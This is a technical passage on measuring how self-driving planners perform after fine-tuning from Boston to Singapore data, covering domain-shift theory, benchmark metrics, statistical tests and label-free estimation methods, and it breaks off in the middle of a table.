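However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and a real city is not chosen to make the network fail. Pedestrians, kerbs and braking distances are much the same everywhere, which is why adaptation often works. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that unlabelled target data provably help in some settings with stronger assumptions. But even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, they find that the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs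 grows, and the number of possible camera images is enormous.

The impossibility theorem does not apply to fine-tuning on labelled Singapore recordings, because the method then has target labels. Those labels provide the evidence about Singapore.

### When aligned features mislead

A popular way to adapt a network without labels is to train its encoder until the features from both cities have the same distribution. A second network predicts which city each set of features came from, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions no better than chance. Matching features and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error.

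*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which both conditions hold and the target error is high. In a driving version, a network must decide whether a vehicle ahead on a two-lane road is oncoming, and in both Boston and Singapore half of the vehicles are in each lane. An encoder that keeps only the lane produces features with identical distributions in the two cities. The rule "left means oncoming" is always correct in Boston and always wrong in Singapore. The original images also show which city the car is in, so a network that used this information could be right in both. By discarding it, the encoder raises λ from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected without Singapore labels.

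Matching features also cause errors when the correct responses occur at different rates in the two cities. Suppose the car should brake in 10 per cent of Boston scenes and 30 per cent of Singapore scenes. If the features have the same distribution in both cities, the network brakes equally often in both. A network with no errors in Boston therefore brakes in 10 per cent of Singapore scenes, so it is wrong in at least 20 per cent of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states a general result of this kind. If the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the source and target label frequencies.

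### Equal source scores, different networks

Source data may also fail to determine what a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere.

In Boston, for example, a network could learn to stay to the right of the centre line, or to stay on the side where the traffic ahead faces away from it. Both rules produce the same paths on Boston roads, so no test there can distinguish them, but only the second works in Singapore. The random starting weights or the order of the training data could determine which rule a network learns. If it learns the first, fine-tuning may correct it, or may correct it only in the kinds of scene that the Singapore recordings contain.

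In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital left out of the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it was not just luck in individual runs. Naeinian and colleagues' three LAW planners, which matched in Boston but not in Singapore, are a similar case, although they differed in backbone or training.

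### Accuracy on the line

Most of the evidence in Miller and colleagues' paper suggests that source scores are informative about the target, and it is the best reason to think so. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on source data and on data from a shifted target. They plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, using the probit function Φ⁻¹ to stretch both scales near 0 and 100 per cent. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

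When the target was a careful re-creation of the source dataset, as with ImageNet and a later version of it, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). R² was still 0.984 for satellite images when the target came from later years and the score was the accuracy in the worst-performing region. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data only moved it along the line. Across these datasets, a model that did better on the source almost always did better on the target.

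Miller and colleagues also examined models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the source task. On satellite images, these models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs they followed a different one. Fine-tuning a Boston network on Singapore is a different situation, but they cite earlier research that also found a linear relation when models were fine-tuned on a new task. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the new task.

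They offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in a space with n dimensions. Moving to the target multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and shifts the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy),

and the deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whichever direction the classifier relies on, so the shift hardly affects its answers. If someone instead chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers, the line can disappear. A move from right-hand to left-hand traffic was not chosen to defeat any network, but it isn't random in this sense either, because it reverses something that every Boston-trained network has had reason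 to learn.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found another exception besides the tumour images. When they added random noise to small photographs, R² fell to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² was 0.93. How well source accuracy predicts target accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the kind of noise.

Later work found that the relation can reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that on some real datasets, the models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy, so choosing a model by its source score would miss the best one for the target. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause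 such a reversal.

The ranking of driving networks can also reverse in a new domain. Of the LAW planners that Naeinian and colleagues trained on Boston data, the one with a DINOv2 backbone had a much larger path error than the standard network in Boston but a smaller one in Singapore. An engineer who chose between the two by their Boston scores would have picked the worse one for Singapore.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the line partly reflects researchers' choice of datasets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) study spurious features, which help a model on the source but are unreliable elsewhere. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited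 show the line, which suggests that these benchmarks don't test for this kind of shift. The side of the road that cars drive on is a spurious feature for a network that moves from Boston to Singapore.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets within benchmarks where source and target accuracy do fall along a line. In one experiment, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays (the source) to tell normal images from abnormal ones, and tested them on a fifth (the target). Over the whole target collection, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of target images with the most negative correlation possible. It found 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the collection, with a correlation of −0.60.

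A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the group chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had only a weak one, so the selected subset is not simply the hardest images. The correlation can therefore be strongly positive over a whole city but negative in a large part of it. The size of that part varies a great deal between datasets. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6 per cent of the target images.

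### A ranking does not give a level of risk

If accuracy on the line held between Boston and Singapore, an engineer could use Boston scores to choose the better of two networks, but would still not know how often either fails in Singapore. That depends on the slope and position of the line. The table shows two invented networks on lines through the origin of the probit plot, with slopes of 0.9 and 0.7.

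| | Failures per 100,000 in the source | In the target, slope 0.9 | In the target, slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 6 | 142 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 99 |

Network B is better in every column, but its target risk is about 28 times as high on the lower slope as on the higher one, and which slope applies cannot be determined from the source results. Both lines would also give a perfect correlation, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of where that line is.

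With enough labelled target data, engineers could fit the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but they could also use that data to measure the network directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating the line without labels, from how often pairs of networks agree. However, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that agreement no longer matches accuracy when spurious features are present, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current label-free methods of predicting performance fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

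The published lines also cover only error rates much higher than a safety target allows. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to measure an error rate of 1 in 100,000, so it cannot show whether the line continues that far. Most of the models on those lines learned the task from source data alone. Fine-tuning on Singapore recordings gives a network information about the shift, so the network may lie well above the line. It may also lose accuracy in Boston while gaining accuracy in Singapore, as did one of the planners that Li and colleagues fine-tuned.

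### What a source test does establish

A large random test of the fine-tuned network in Boston estimates how often it fails there, which the company needs to know if it will keep using the network in that city.

The test can also reveal faults that matter outside Boston. If a network brakes late for pedestrians in clear weather on a straight Boston road, the engineers have good reason to expect the same in Singapore until they have evidence that fine-tuning fixed it. Good results carry over less easily, because a low failure rate for one type of scenario applies in Singapore only if the scenes look similar enough to the network, the correct response is the same, and fine-tuning has not changed how the network handles them. Engineers can check the correct response against local traffic rules, but they have to test the fine-tuned network on scenes from Singapore to check the other two conditions.

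## What do average scores hide?

A test on Singapore recordings evaluates the fine-tuned network in its new city, but engineers usually report the result as an average over thousands of mostly uneventful moments. A network can score better on average and still become more dangerous, because the few plans that would injure someone hardly affect the average.

### A smaller path error with more collisions

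Yasarla and colleagues also fine-tuned the small version of SparseDrive for poor light instead of a new city, using labelled low-light images. On darkened nuScenes images, L2 error fell 5 per cent after fine-tuning, from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but the open-loop collision rate rose from 0.145 to 0.228 per cent.

The two measures can disagree because L2 error gives every sample the same weight. If fine-tuning made five plans out of 6,000 worse by a metre each, the average error would rise by less than a millimetre. A 3-centimetre improvement in the other plans would hide this, even if all five ended in a collision with another car.

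The rise in collisions may be due to chance. The validation set has about 6,000 samples, so the rates correspond to roughly 9 and 14 colliding plans. These counts are approximate because the published rate does not seem to be a simple share of samples. Both networks planned from the same images, so only the samples where one collided and the other did not help to compare them. If fine-tuning made no difference, the old and new networks are equally likely to be the one that collided in each of these samples.

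The published rates do not show how many collisions the networks shared. If they shared none, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 14 40 per cent of the time. If the new network repeated all nine of the old one's collisions, they differ only in its five extra collisions, and chance would give all five to the same network 6 per cent of the time. Neither figure is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The evidence is weaker still because the samples are half a second apart and come from only about 150 scenes. One badly planned approach to a parked lorry could account for several collisions.

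The result doesn't show that the fine-tuned network is safe either. Even if the samples were independent, 14 collisions in 6,000 would be compatible with a true collision rate from 0.13 to 0.39 per cent. Engineers would need about 42,000 independent samples for each network, seven times the size of this validation set, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.145 to 0.228 per cent.

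The set is large enough to detect a bigger change. On images with motion blur, fine-tuning cut the collision rate from 0.369 to 0.118 per cent, or from about 22 samples to 7. If the samples are independent, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Some mistakes matter more than others

Average detection scores such as mean average precision also hide how dangerous a miss is, because they count a missed pedestrian in the car's path the same as one behind a fence.

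Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by how much its mistakes would change the car's plan. They trained a planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. The planner receives a map and the positions of nearby objects over the last two seconds. For each 30-centimetre square of ground, it estimates the probability that the car will be there at a given future moment. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two forecasts:

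PKL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

Here p is the forecast from the true objects, q is the forecast from the detected ones, and the sum covers all squares x and all future moments. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

A simplified example with invented figures has one future moment and two squares the car could occupy, one before a crossing and one beyond it. If the planner's input includes a pedestrian on the crossing, it gives a 90 per cent chance that the car stops before the crossing. Without her, it gives 5 per cent. Missing her therefore scores 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. A pedestrian behind a fence might raise the chance of stopping only from 4 to 5 per cent, so missing that pedestrian scores about 0.001.

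Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. The standard nuScenes detection score was nearly the same whichever vehicles were removed, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. In scenes where the two metrics disagreed, human judges agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, scored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL and found that it was only somewhat correlated with mean average precision and responded differently to dense traffic, speed and junctions.

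Engineers could compute PKL for a fine-tuned network that produces a list of objects, but the score depends on the planner used to compute it. A planner trained only on Boston paths might give too little weight to a cyclist in the left-hand lane, so it should learn from Singapore paths too. PKL also measures how much detection errors change the plan, not how much harm they cause. In the example, detecting a pedestrian who isn't there on an empty crossing scores 2.0, nearly as much as missing a real one, although an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous.

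### Open-loop scores and actual driving

In an open-loop test the car never follows the plan, and better weighting does not fix this. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and every plan points one degree too far right. The L2 error over three seconds is about 0.31 metres, lower than any of the Boston or Singapore results above. But if the car followed these plans and the network never corrected itself, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the lane line after about five seconds. In Singapore, oncoming traffic may be on the other side of that line. If the plans alternated between one degree right and one degree left, the L2 error would be the same, but the car would only weave slightly.

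Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely prediction error tracks driving performance. They trained 45 steering networks in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested them in a second town with unfamiliar weather. Among the half of the networks with the lowest squared steering error, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude. Of two networks with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

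The choice of test images made a large difference. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side-facing cameras, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what the car would see if it had veered off course, so they test whether the network would steer back.

Offline error is still an imperfect guide to how more recent networks drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a TransFuser planner on longer CARLA routes. The two metrics that had looked most promising in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Weighting each error by the network's own uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.69, though this may be somewhat too high because the researchers optimised how the metric combines different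 errors.

The earlier shortcut of extrapolating from the car's own motion works even without cameras. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a simple network that receives the car's speed and past path but no camera or lidar data. Its L2 error on nuScenes was about 20 per cent lower than that of planners with cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that networks with cameras also rely mainly on the car's own motion when they receive it as an input. One reason is that about 75 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025). In that study, setting the speed input of the planner VAD to zero raised its L2 error by more than 800 per cent.

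Average scores can hide how poorly a network without cameras handles turns. In Yasarla and colleagues' comparison, such a network almost matched SparseDrive over the whole validation set, with an L2 error of 0.66 metres against 0.65. But on the 689 samples where the car had to turn, its collision rate was 1.40 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent for SparseDrive.

A car's recent motion probably predicts its next three seconds about as well in Singapore as in Boston. A low L2 error after fine-tuning may therefore reflect extrapolation from that motion more than adaptation to Singapore's roads. Engineers can check by blanking the camera images and scoring the network again. If the L2 error barely changes, the test did not measure whether the network can interpret the scene.

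### How newer benchmarks narrow the gap

Three benchmarks replace or supplement L2 error with scores for collisions, progress and staying on the road. They differ in how much the car's own actions affect the test.

| Benchmark | What the network sees | Other vehicles | Can errors build up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | One recorded moment | Follow the recording | No |
| NAVSIM v2 | One recorded moment, then artificial views from about 4 seconds later | React to the car | Over two plans |
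| Bench2Drive | Simulated images along a whole route | React to the car | Yes |

*NAVSIM* (2024) showed that its score matched closed-loop results better than an earlier open-loop score did. However, the first version does not check the direction of travel, so a network that drove on the wrong side of an empty Singapore road might lose few points. The second version adds checks for direction of travel, traffic lights and lane keeping.

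In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues developed the two-stage test in NAVSIM v2. Before testing any planner, they generate camera images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side. Each planner first plans from the recorded images, then from the generated ones. The generated views closest to where its first plan ended count most, so a planner that drifts to one side is tested mainly on whether it can recover from there. The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages.

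Cao and colleagues compared these scores with closed-loop driving in the nuPlan simulator for 83 planners. The two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for a single-stage score. L2-type errors had almost no relation to closed-loop scores. But nuPlan gave these planners the true positions of surrounding objects, so the result doesn't cover mistakes in interpreting camera images. Aich and colleagues found that the original NAVSIM score was less closely related to driving in CARLA than in nuPlan.

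Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to test which metrics predict this score. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and the driving score, although the figures in its table give only −0.14. For eight planners, the correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90. With so few planners, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5.

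A metric that correlates strongly with the driving score may not correlate strongly with safety. NAVSIM's collision component had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for its progress component. SafeDrive scored best of the eight planners on the collision component but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute that ranking to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. An engineer who chose a network by its driving score could therefore reject the most cautious one.

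The rankings can also change when both the simulator and the scenes are new. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners on NAVSIM data and tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs scenes from real images. The planner that scored highest on NAVSIM v2's difficult scenes (49.2) scored 10.3 in HUGSIM and completed an average of 12 per cent of each route. Another planner scored 35.8 on the same NAVSIM scenes and 28.6 in HUGSIM.

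Comparisons between two versions of the same planner were more consistent. Zhang and colleagues changed how three planners learned from images, and all three improved in both tests. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which also leaves the design unchanged. But in the experiment described earlier from *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuning reduced a planner's open-loop error and worsened its closed-loop driving.

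### New errors after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add skills to a network, but it can also remove them, which machine-learning researchers call forgetting. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, trained networks to predict lane changes from motorway recordings. Almost all of them scored above 95 per cent on recordings from the source collection and below 35 per cent on a second collection. He then fine-tuned one network on the second collection. Its accuracy on both collections became similar to that of a network never trained on the source data.

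De Candido reduced forgetting by adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal features close to their old values. With a weight ζ between 0 and 1, training minimises

(1 − ζ) × (error on target data) + ζ × (average squared change in features).

At ζ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and as ζ approaches 1 the network barely adapts.

Forgetting matters even if the car never returns to Boston. Suppose the Boston recordings include many ambulances forcing their way through traffic and the smaller Singapore set includes none. Fine-tuning on the Singapore set may weaken the network's response to ambulances. A test set drawn from the same Singapore recordings would not reveal this, but rerunning the Boston scenes with ambulances could.

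A comparison of averages also hides which cases changed. A negative flip is a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in average error depends only on the difference between the two:

new error rate − old error rate = (negative flips − positive flips) / number of cases.

The average score of a fine-tuned network with 10 negative and 74 positive flips improves by the same amount as that of one with 500 negative and 564 positive flips, although the second has 50 times as many new faults. To count flips, engineers have to run the original and fine-tuned networks on the same scenes and record each network's result on every scene.

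Suppose they run both networks on 2,000 separate Singapore scenes and record whether each plan is acceptable. In 200 of the scenes, a pedestrian crosses while the car turns right. These figures are invented.

| | All scenes | Pedestrian during a right turn | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,774 | 170 | 1,604 |
| Positive flips | 104 | 4 | 100 |
| Negative flips | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 82 | 10 | 72 |
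| Old accuracy | 90.7% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| New accuracy | 93.9% | 87.0% | 94.7% |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points, while failures in the pedestrian scenes nearly double, from 14 to 26.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such differences. It ignores the scenes where the networks agree and compares the numbers of negative flips, b, and positive flips, c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

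For all scenes, χ² is 64²/144, or 28.4. If the networks were equally accurate, a value this large would occur by chance about once in 10 million tests. For the pedestrian scenes, χ² is 12²/20, or 7.2. With only 20 flips, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as for the coin tosses above, and the result is 1.2 per cent. The overall improvement and the decline in the pedestrian scenes are therefore both unlikely to be due to chance.

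The test assumes that the cases are independent, so each scene should count once, however many frames it contains. An engineer who tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so it is best to choose the safety-relevant groups before seeing the results. For those groups, finding no significant decline is weak reassurance, since a small group may have too few flips to reveal one. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable increase in failures in advance and require enough data to rule out a larger one.

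### Reporting results by group

Results by group can reveal differences that an average mostly hides. Codevilla and colleagues used real dashboard videos to score two networks that had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. The networks' overall accuracies were 78.0 and 83.3 per cent. They were almost equal on straight driving, at 90.0 and 90.4 per cent, but scored 32.4 and 50.7 per cent in turns.

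For Singapore, useful groups might include right turns across traffic, pedestrians at night, motorcycles between lanes and heavy rain. If group g makes up a share w_g of scenarios and the network fails in a proportion R_g of that group's scenarios, the average failure rate is Σ w_g R_g. This average cannot exceed the worst-group rate, which is the largest R_g, even if right turns or rain become more common. That holds only if the groups cover every scenario the car meets and the failure rate within each group stays the same.

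Measuring the failure rate for each group of scenes takes far more data than measuring an average. To estimate a failure rate to within about a quarter of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need to observe roughly 60 failures. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, that takes about 6,000 independent scenes in every group. If a group makes up 2 per cent of driving, collecting those scenes at random means recording about 300,000 scenes in total. Engineers can avoid most of that work by seeking out the rare scenes, but they must then estimate separately how common each group is before calculating an average.

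The worst group's measured failure rate also tends to be too high when groups are small. Suppose a network's true failure rate is 2 per cent in each of 20 groups, and engineers test 100 scenes per group. There is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 5 per cent or more. Engineers should therefore test the apparent worst group again on new scenes before concluding that it is worse than the rest.

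Dividing the data more finely soon leaves too little in each group. For example, five attributes (weather, light, road type, manoeuvre and nearest road user) with four values each produce 1,024 combinations. The 6,000 samples in the nuScenes validation set would average about six per combination, and many combinations would have none.

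## How can target performance be measured with few labels?

A test car can record hundreds of hours of Singapore traffic at modest cost. The recordings include the human driver's path, which is enough to compute L2 error, but a person still has to label each scene by judging whether the fine-tuned network's plan was acceptable. Engineers may be able to afford only a few hundred of these labels. If the labelled scenes are chosen randomly and kept out of training, a few hundred are enough to estimate a failure rate of a few per cent with a known margin of error. Methods that use no Singapore labels can help to choose a network or find its faults, but their estimates carry no guarantee unless engineers make assumptions that only labels could check.

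### Keeping the test separate

Fine-tuning fits the network to its training scenes, so its scores on them overestimate its performance on new scenes. Scores are also too high on scenes that engineers use for early stopping (halting training when the score on held-out scenes stops improving) or for choosing between versions of the network. Engineers therefore need at least three sets of Singapore scenes: one for fine-tuning, one for making these choices and one for the final test.

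Assigning frames to the sets at random does not keep the sets separate, because frames half a second apart are nearly identical, and two drives along the same street share its kerbs, lanes and buildings even if they are months apart. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene. For the standard nuScenes split, *MapLightning* (2026) reports a 79.4 per cent overlap between training and validation data, using a distance threshold of 5 metres.

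To measure the effect of this overlap, Poh and colleagues divided NAVSIM's four cities into separate regions for training, validation and testing. They trained one version of each planner on the original split and another on the geographic split, then compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had been trained on. DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, scored 6.1 points lower with the geographic split (81.4 against 87.5). A planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower.

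Nearly all of DiffusionDrive's performance loss came from places that the original training drives had passed. In Singapore, the gap was 6.5 points at those places and 0.4 points elsewhere. Planners trained on the original split also predicted roads that weren't visible to any camera, which they could only have memorized.

Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive on nuScenes with a geographic split based on one from *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023). Its L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent. The two splits have different test scenes, so some of the increase may reflect harder scenes. Still, the Singapore recordings in nuScenes come from only three districts, so part of the improvement that Yasarla and colleagues found after fine-tuning may come from memorising particular streets.

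Engineers should therefore assign whole routes or districts to each set. They should also separate the sets by date, because drives on the same day share weather, roadworks and parked cars. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives similar advice and describes a method for searching for near-duplicate images across the sets.

Memorizing a street is useful if the car will drive there, at least until the road layout changes. If the operating area includes both recorded and unrecorded streets, engineers should test both and report the results separately, because results from recorded streets are weak evidence of performance on the others.

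Correlation between frames also reduces the effective size of a test set. If each drive supplies m frames and the results of any two frames from one drive have correlation ρ, then n frames are equivalent to n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 40 frames per drive and a correlation of 0.3, 6,000 frames are equivalent to about 470 independent ones. Poh and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping over whole drives. They draw drives at random with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this 2,000 times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) resamples whole scenarios for the same reason.

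### How a test set wears out

A separate test set loses its value if engineers keep using it to choose networks. Suppose they test 20 fine-tuned versions, each with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, on the same 500 scenes. Each version should fail in about ten scenes, but some will do better by luck. If the results are independent, the best version will fail in fewer than five scenes on average, an apparent rate of about 0.9 per cent. Its true rate is still 2 per cent, as a new set of scenes would probably show.

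If engineers fix all 20 versions before seeing any test results, they can correct for choosing among them by calculating each confidence interval at 99.75 per cent instead of 95. This correction fails if they use the results to design the next version, because the test scenes have then influenced the training. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the development team to hold the final test set, record every use and replace the set when a result leads to a change in the network.

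### Reweighting the source results

Importance weighting uses labelled Boston scenes to estimate risk in Singapore. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the fine-tuned network fails in scene x and 0 if it does not. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the probabilities of the scene in the source and the target. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns the target risk into a source average:

R_T(f′) = Σ p_T(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_S(x) [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] ℓ(x) = average over the source of w(x) ℓ(x),

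where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the density ratio. Engineers run the fine-tuned network on n labelled Boston scenes and calculate (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ). On average this gives the right answer if the weights are correct, the same responses count as failures in both cities, and every scene that can occur in Singapore can also occur in Boston.

In the earlier example, a motorcycle passing between lanes made up 0.01 per cent of scenarios in Boston and 2 per cent in Singapore. Its weight is 2/0.01, or 200, while every other scenario has a weight of about 0.98. A sample of 100,000 Boston scenarios contains only about ten with such a motorcycle, and those ten are all the evidence there is about the situation that causes most of the risk in Singapore.

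The true risk in Singapore was 21 failures per 100,000. Most Boston tests contain no rare failure and give an estimate of about 1 per 100,000, while a single rare failure adds 200 per 100,000. The method is correct on average but far off in almost every test. Even if the network handles all ten rare scenarios well, its failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That alone would mean about 520 failures per 100,000 in Singapore.

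The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, can miss this problem. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a rule of thumb for it, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². This measures how unevenly the weights are spread, regardless of which scenes contain the failures. Here it comes to about 20,000, which seems ample even though the failures are concentrated in the ten scenes with the largest weight.

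The method also fails for situations that never occur in Boston. There are no source scenes to reweight, so these situations add nothing to the average, as if the network never failed in them.

The weights are also hard to obtain, since nobody can calculate the probability of a particular camera image. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions the option of weighting broad groups of scenes instead. This assumes that, within each group, the network fails equally often in both cities, but a junction at night may be harder in Singapore than in Boston.

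### Estimates without target labels

Other methods estimate accuracy from the network's own outputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works for classifiers. Engineers score the network's confidence on each labelled source image, then set a threshold so that the share of source images below it equals the network's source error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is the estimate of target error. For example, if a network that decides whether to brake is wrong on 4 per cent of Boston images, engineers set the threshold so that 4 per cent of those images fall below it. If 9 per cent of Singapore images fall below it, the estimated error there is 9 per cent.

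The method assumes that the threshold that matches confidence to errors in one domain also does so in the other. This was often approximately true in Garg and colleagues' tests. On re-created versions of ImageNet, estimates from the best form of ATC were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But when the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes, they were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, depending on which of four datasets was used. A new city can bring similar changes, such as unfamiliar kinds of lorry or motorcycle.

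Garg and colleagues also proved that source labels and unlabelled target images are enough to determine a classifier's target accuracy only if, together with the assumptions, they are enough to determine the correct target labels. For example, a network that has learned to keep right may do so with high confidence in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, so its confidence can't be used to detect the mistake.

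The second method, *Agreement-on-the-Line*, uses several networks. For every pair, engineers measure how often the two networks give the same answer in each domain, which requires no labels. They plot target agreement against source agreement on the probit scale and fit a line. If the points lie close to the line, the engineers assume that accuracy follows the same line and use its slope and intercept to estimate each network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A more elaborate version also uses each network's agreement with the others in the target domain.

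Unlike ATC, this method offers a check on its estimates, which is whether the agreement line is straight. The more elaborate version had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the line was straight, and about 5 points on two where it was not (tumour images and wildlife photographs). But the check can fail, because spurious features can break the relationship between agreement and accuracy.

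Fine-tuned networks that start from the same weights and train briefly may end up so similar that they share their mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways to vary fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model. Only random starting weights in the head, the final layers that produce the answer, reliably gave the pattern the method requires. An engineer who fine-tunes one Boston planner several times from identical weights should not expect the method to work.

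Recent papers evaluate parts of the driving task without labels. *LanePerf* (2025) adapted five methods from image classification to lane detection and tested them under three kinds of domain shift. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on average confidence tend to be too optimistic after a shift. It proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. That comparison could give inaccurate estimates in a new city, where the true mix may also have changed.

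*Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) compares object detectors by how consistently they place boxes when an image undergoes harmless changes. Its theory links consistency to correctness only in an idealised setting, and a detector can repeat the same mistake in every version of an image. All three papers concern detection, and none of their methods estimates how often an end-to-end network plans an unsafe path.

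### Adding cheap predictions to a random sample

If engineers label a random sample of the data, they can use automatic predictions without assuming they are accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of predictions with a small set of labels. The predictions give a first estimate, and the labels show the predictions' average error.

In this invented example, engineers have 20,000 unlabelled Singapore scenes from separate drives and a program that checks whether each planned path is acceptable. They choose another 400 scenes at random from the same driving and ask reviewers to label them.

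| | Reviewer: acceptable | Reviewer: failure |
|---|---|---|
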